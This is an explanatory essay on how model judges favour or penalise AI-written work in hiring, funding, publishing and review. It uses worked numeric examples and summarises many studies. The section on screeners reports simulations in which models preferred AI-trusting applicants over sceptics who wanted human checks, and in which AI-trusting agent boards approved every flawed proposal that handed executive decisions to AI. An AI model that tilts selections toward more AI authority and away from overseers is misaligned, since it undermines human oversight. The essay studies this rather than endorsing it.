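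Recruiters can act on their views of AI writing only among the applications they see. If a recruiter receives twenty letters from a screening model and never opens the rejected ones, they can turn down an AI-written letter but can't replace it with a human-written one that the model left out. At Jobindex, recruiters corrected more of the skew by searching the database than by choosing from the model's list.

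## Which preference prevails as models do more of the judging?

When people and models disagree about AI-made work, the outcome depends on how an organisation combines their judgements. The organisation might average their scores, let a model reject work before anyone reads it, or show a model's opinion to a person who then decides. The worked examples of these arrangements use illustrative numbers, which are roughly the size of effects found in experiments but don't come from a working pipeline.

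### Averaging the scores

Suppose a funding body averages ratings from people and from a model. Let *h* be how much higher people rate AI-made proposals than human-made ones, *m* the same difference for the model, and *w* the model's share of the final score. Both differences are in standard deviations, and a negative value means AI-made work does worse. Then:

net effect = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *m*

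With *h* = −0.3 and *m* = +0.2, the net effect is −0.3 + 0.5*w*, which is zero at *w* = 0.6. AI-made proposals are therefore penalized when the model has less than 60% of the weight and favored when it has more.

In this example people like both kinds of text equally, so the −0.3 comes entirely from disclosure. If applicants hide their AI use and nobody suspects it, *h* becomes 0 and the net effect is 0.2*w*, so any positive weight for the model favours AI-made proposals. If applicants disclose their AI use and the model is also shown the disclosure and lowers its rating by 0.4 because of it, *m* falls from +0.2 to −0.2. Human-made proposals then stay ahead at every weight, because both people and the model favour them.

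A funder should check what the model's prompt contains before debating how much weight to give the model's judgment. It is hard to predict how strongly a given model will react to a disclosure, since Haverals and Martin found large label effects and Popov found small ones.

A model's official weight can also differ from its actual influence on the ranking. Suppose human scores typically vary by 1.5 points and the model's by only 0.3, because it gives nearly everything a 6 or 7. If the organisers average the raw scores equally, the model has a sixth of the influence (0.3 / (0.3 + 1.5)). If they first rescale both sets of scores to the same spread, the model has half the influence at the same official weight.

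### Passing a gate

When a model screens first, the pass rates of the two stages multiply. Suppose 100 AI-made and 100 human-made letters arrive, and the model passes 60 of the AI-made letters and 40 of the human-made ones. A recruiter then accepts 20% of the remaining AI-made letters and 25% of the human-made ones, which leaves 12 AI-made letters and 10 human-made ones. The ratio of AI-made to human-made letters is 60/40 × 20/25 = 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If the recruiter accepts only 15% of the AI-made letters, 9 remain against 10 human-made ones. The numbers are equal when the recruiter accepts about 16.7% of the AI-made letters, two-thirds of the rate for human-made ones.

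In the first case, an audit of the recruiter's decisions would show a preference for human writing, even though most of the successful applicants would have used AI. The totals also depend on how many letters of each kind arrive. With 300 AI-made and 100 human-made letters, even the harsher recruiter would accept 27 AI-made letters and 10 human-made ones.

A small preference has more effect at a strict gate. Suppose the model's scores for human-made work follow a bell curve, and its scores for AI-made work follow the same curve shifted up by 0.3 standard deviations. If the bar is *c* standard deviations above the human-made average, then:

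pass ratio = [1 − Φ(*c* − 0.3)] / [1 − Φ(*c*)]

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table's last column shows how harsh the recruiter would have to be to cancel the model's preference.

| Human-made work that passes | AI-made work that passes | Pass ratio | Recruiter's acceptance rate for AI-made work, relative to human-made, that restores balance |
|---|---|---|---|
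| 50% | 61.8% | 1.24 | 81% |
| 20% | 29.4% | 1.47 | 68% |
| 5% | 8.9% | 1.79 | 56% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.14 | 47% |

The model's preference is the same size in every row, but the ratio grows because a bell curve thins out quickly towards the top, so a small shift puts proportionally more work above a high cutoff than a low one.

Strictness also magnifies a human penalty, so when the human and model preferences are equal and opposite, the stage that rejects more work has more effect on the outcome. Suppose the recruiter penalizes AI-made letters by 0.3 standard deviations, the model favors them by the same amount, and the two sets of scores are unrelated. If the model passes half the human-made letters and the recruiter accepts 5% of those, an AI-made letter is 0.64 times as likely to succeed as a human-made one. If the model passes 5% and the recruiter accepts half of those, it is 1.36 times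 as likely.

When applications surge, the model's stage tends to become the stricter one, because a recruiter can still read only so many letters. If the share of human-made letters that pass falls from a third to a sixth, the pass ratio produced by the same 0.3 shift rises from 1.34 to 1.51. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes similar pressure in science, where AI helps authors produce papers faster than people can review them.

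A good second judge can partly correct the gate's bias without knowing who used AI. Suppose the model measures quality perfectly except for an undeserved bonus of 0.3 standard deviations for AI-made letters. The AI-made letters that pass a 5% gate are then on average about 0.25 standard deviations weaker than the human-made ones that pass. A recruiter who reads carefully will accept fewer of the AI-made letters, but can't recover the human-made letters that fell just short of the gate.

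### Following advice

A model may have no formal vote and still have a large influence. If the people in a process follow the model's recommendation a fraction *f* of the time and otherwise judge for themselves, its effective weight is:

effective weight = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

When a person makes every decision, *w* is 0 and the effective weight is *f*. With the earlier values of −0.3 and +0.2, AI-made work is then favored overall if people follow the model more than 60% of the time. If the model has 30% of the formal weight, the threshold falls to about 43%.

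People sometimes agree with a model by chance, so their rate of agreement overstates how often they follow it. Participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues chose the group that the model favoured up to 90% of the time, but they would have chosen it about half the time without advice. If *f* is the share of choices in which people follow the model, solving *f* + 0.5 × (1 − *f*) = 0.9 gives *f* = 0.8. In the illustrative case, that is enough to turn a human penalty of 0.3 into a net advantage of 0.1 for AI-made work. This calculation assumes that people follow the model equally often on all work. A recruiter who overrides high scores mainly when an applicant discloses AI use would preserve more of the human penalty.

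People may also use advice differently once they are used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) separates a tool's immediate effect from the further effect of habituation, and shows that habituation needn't mean blind trust, since people might learn to follow a tool when it is likely to be right and ignore it when it isn't. In *Tailored to you* (2026), repeated conversations with AI advisers increased participants' stated intention to accept and act on AI suggestions, though they may not do so in practice.

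Applicants' preferences may limit a model's formal authority in hiring. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked people to choose between hiring processes. Compared with a process in which AI decides alone, people were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose one in which a human decides after AI makes suggestions, and 25.7 points more likely to choose one in which a human decides after AI screens applicants. Employers can therefore satisfy most of this demand while still letting AI screen applicants, and a person who nearly always follows the model would formally satisfy it.

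### How writers respond

Cost gives organisations a reason to hand more judging to models. For an experiment in Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), *When an AI Judges Your Work*, ChatGPT graded about 4,000 picture captions for $11.67, plus a day of programming. Three graduate students graded the same captions for $6,480 and took 54 hours each on average.

The 208 people who wrote the captions knew whether a person or ChatGPT would decide their bonuses. Those who expected ChatGPT pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, and those who expected a person did so in 10.4%. Pasting is only an indirect sign of AI use, but the difference suggests that people may submit more AI-made work when models judge it, even before they learn which work the models rate higher.

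ChatGPT scored the captions written for it lower than those written for a person, with averages of 6.05 and 6.32 out of 9. The human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, largely because they liked pasted text, but after adjustment for length, both ChatGPT and the human graders scored those captions lower. Some people may try less hard when they think no person will read their work.

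Writers can also bring *h* closer to zero by not disclosing their AI use, as most already do. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models this choice for online creators. In the model, viewers value work less when they learn that AI made it, whether from the creator or from the platform's detector, and less still if the creator hid it. Better detection would therefore raise the human penalty again and encourage disclosure.

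Writers with repeated access to a model judge can revise their work until it scores well. Wang and colleagues describe controlled studies in which authors could raise an AI reviewer's scores without improving the scientific evidence. There is less evidence on how authors adapt once a conference introduces rules against this.

Writing to suit a model may also put readers off. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ranked 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit by their votes relative to other answers to the same question. When they asked models to write more engaging answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, popularity was more associated with emotion and memorable expression, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with lower popularity.

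That conflict may not last, because AI can adapt to readers too. Zhang and colleagues had models cut and rewrite the over-explained passages in their answers. People preferred the revised answers to human-written ones in 67.4% of comparisons, although they more often thought the human-written ones were by humans.

### What retraining does to the model's taste

A model's preference for AI text can change between versions. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, studied this in search models, which rank passages by how well their meaning matches a question. They mixed human passages with versions rewritten by Llama 2. On questions about scientific claims, the model Contriever at first scored 27.7 for ranking the right human passages at the top and 22.7 for the AI versions. After training on a standard set of search questions, it scored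 24.0 for human passages and 31.0 for AI ones.

That training set predates ChatGPT, so a model can come to prefer AI text without training on any. Training on AI-written passages produced a pronounced preference for them. Search models are much simpler than the models that grade essays, but the results show that such a preference isn't built into every system that reads text.

A model trained on human choices doesn't necessarily share human taste. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, which developers train to predict which answer people will choose. The models relied too much on surface features such as length, and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of tests. These features correlated positively with the models' choices (0.36) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that a judge trained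 on human ratings may also pick up people's prejudices.

If developers instead use model judgements as training data, one generation of models could pass its preferences to the next. Including some human judgements can help prevent this. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses them to estimate and correct the model's bias, and reports better results than simply mixing human and model judgements.

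General progress in AI models has not yet removed their preference for AI-made work. In August 2026, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* reported that a model judge strongly favoured AI-written stories over human ones and disagreed sharply with human judges, though neither the model nor the humans knew who had written the stories. On some measures of creativity, the model gave every AI story the same score, even when different models had written them.

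### People growing used to AI work

The human penalty may shrink or even reverse in people who judge AI work every day. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Over seven months in 2025, the programmers approved 30.1% of these changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. In January, reviewers in a set of shared projects approved 30.7% of AI changes and 37.8% of human ones. By June, they approved AI changes about 10 percentage points more often than human ones.

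The reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review by the end, which Yu and colleagues interpret as declining scrutiny. But the agents received updates during those months, and better code needs fewer comments. Without a separate measure of code quality, the study can't show how much of the change came from habit rather than better code.

Readers of fiction may change more slowly, since authorship matters more for a story than it usually does for working code. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers with negative attitudes to AI were less willing to recommend stories labelled as AI-written, while those with positive attitudes showed little or no penalty. Warmer public attitudes could therefore shrink *h*. However, the experiment used only two short, uplifting stories, and the AI label still made readers think much less time had gone into the writing.

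### Whether the final audience objects

Most judges choose on behalf of someone else. If readers avoid AI-written novels, a publisher whose model keeps selecting them should lose money and have a reason to change the model. Publishers do sometimes react to a book's origin. Hachette dropped the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 when outside analysts concluded that AI had produced most of the text (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*).

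Sales figures suggest that readers' resistance to AI text is fairly weak. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran detection software on 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon, none of which disclosed AI use. Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of sales in their launch periods. But their share of all sales in the sample rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

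AI books can gain sales share like this even if each one sells worse than a human book, because there are so many more of them. In the same way, 300 mediocre letters can produce more interviews than 100 good ones. Since the books carried no labels, their weaker sales can't be a disclosure penalty. Buyers may have disliked the writing or suspected AI, or the authors may have promoted their books less.

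Some readers do complain when they suspect that AI wrote a book. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) found such suspicions in 4.4% of 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers, and in 35.1% of those for books about generative AI. The reviewers who suspected AI also complained more about shallow content, so they were objecting partly to the quality of the books. The book with the most such complaints still had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI, so a publisher watching average ratings could easily miss the complaints.

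### Screeners that favour people who trust AI

Models might also change who decides how much power models get. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, simulated this in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o rewrote the introduction to each of 566 real résumés to express trust in AI, professional scepticism about it, or neutral familiarity with it. A fourth version didn't mention AI. Seven models then chose between versions of the same person's résumé.

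All seven models preferred the trusting version to the sceptical one, by 42 to 81 points (wins minus losses per 100 comparisons). The sceptical applicant, who knew AI but insisted on human checks, lost consistently. Trust didn't always help, since two of the models preferred the neutral version to the trusting one.

In the second stage, simulated boards of five GPT-4o agents voted on short business proposals, some with one fatal flaw, such as a regulatory breach or an arithmetic error. All the members of a board had the same attitude to AI. Trusting and sceptical boards each approved 97.5% of the sound proposals, but trusting boards also approved 86.5% of the flawed ones, compared with 14.9% for sceptical boards. Trusting boards approved every flawed proposal that would hand executive decisions to AI agents.

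Describing a proposal as AI-generated did not change approval among trusting boards but lowered it by 9.1 percentage points among sceptical ones. In the averaging formula, a screener that removed sceptics would move *h* towards zero. It would also leave decisions to people more willing to increase *w*.

This loop would probably be weaker in practice than in the simulation. The trusting agents' instructions described human judgement as often slow or biased and AI as objective, so it is unsurprising that these agents favoured delegation. Mao and colleagues also chose the boards' members themselves instead of using the people the screeners had selected.

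The screening effect was much smaller when the models compared different applicants. GPT-4o's preference for trusting over sceptical applicants fell from 81 points to about 6. If it filled each of five seats independently from equal numbers of trusting and sceptical applicants, with tied comparisons split evenly, the chance of a trusting majority would rise only from 50% to about 55%. Repeated rounds of hiring and promotion could increase it further.

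Employers may also ask a model directly whether to automate. *BiasLab* (2026), which tested models' leanings on workplace questions, found that the models uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring. The test measured responses to general propositions, so it doesn't show how often a model's advice changes an employer's policy.

### The "gate tax"

Laurito and colleagues argue that a preference for AI text could impose a "gate tax" on people who write for themselves. If institutions use models to sort many pitches, people will have to buy access to a good writing model to be judged fairly. Those who can't afford one will lose opportunities, while everyone else will be paying to avoid the judging model's mistake. In the illustrative gate, where 60% of AI-made and 40% of human-made letters pass, someone who writes without AI needs 15 applications to get as many through as an AI user gets from 10.

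They also describe a more speculative future in which companies keep the best models for their own autonomous agents, so ordinary people can't buy access to the models that would help them compete. These agents might deal mostly with each other. People would lose contracts and then have less capital to compete for the next ones. Eventually the resulting gap could become a statistically sound reason to avoid human suppliers, even for a judge with no preference about prose.

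The disadvantage from model preferences may be modest for someone who can use any decent chatbot. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same applicants and nine of them score the results from 1 to 10. All nine gave lower scores to letters from two small models that can run free on a laptop. Judged on the letter alone, the less favoured of the two scored 0.53 points below the average for the same applicants, while the most favoured of the eleven scored 0.45 above it. In the worst pairing of writing models, weaker applicants who used the better-liked model displaced about 1.8 of 25 strong applicants.

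But GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller commercial model, scored almost as well as the favourite when judged on letters alone, and better than its successor GPT-5-mini. Pagan and colleagues use the laptop models to represent applicants without a paid subscription, yet many such applicants can use a free online chatbot, as the Dutch students did. Applicants also may not need the same model as the employer. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of Laurito and colleagues' data, found no detectable bonus for a model's own writing, although some of Pagan and colleagues' evaluators did show one. Pagan and colleagues' experiment included no human-written letters, so it can't measure the effect of refusing to use AI at all.

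### Could the advantage disappear?

The model's preference may matter less when the model has better evidence about the applicant. When Pagan and colleagues' evaluators were given the applicant's CV as well as the letter, the largest average advantage for any writing model fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. An employer could reduce the advantage further by giving the letter less weight or replacing the letter with a work sample. The advantage also shrinks as more applicants use AI, though the few who don't could still be at a disadvantage.

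Competition might also reduce bias in hiring. Laurito and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's argument that prejudice is expensive for employers. A company that rejects good applicants because of their prose leaves them for its rivals, which can hire better people for the same money. Under perfect competition, the effect of biased employers disappears over time. The same pressure should push AI companies to sell screening models that find good workers. Results from search models suggest that different training can change what a model favours.

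Laurito and colleagues also point to later economic models in which bias persists because finding workers is costly or employers aren't fully rational. Becker's argument holds only if some rivals are free of the bias, which is less likely if most of them rent their screening models from the same few companies. The losses must also be large enough to notice. An employer that misses one or two strong applicants in 25 will rarely see them succeed elsewhere, and it has no performance records for people it never hired. To check for such mistakes, it could send recruiters a random sample of the applications its model rejected, without identifying them as rejections.
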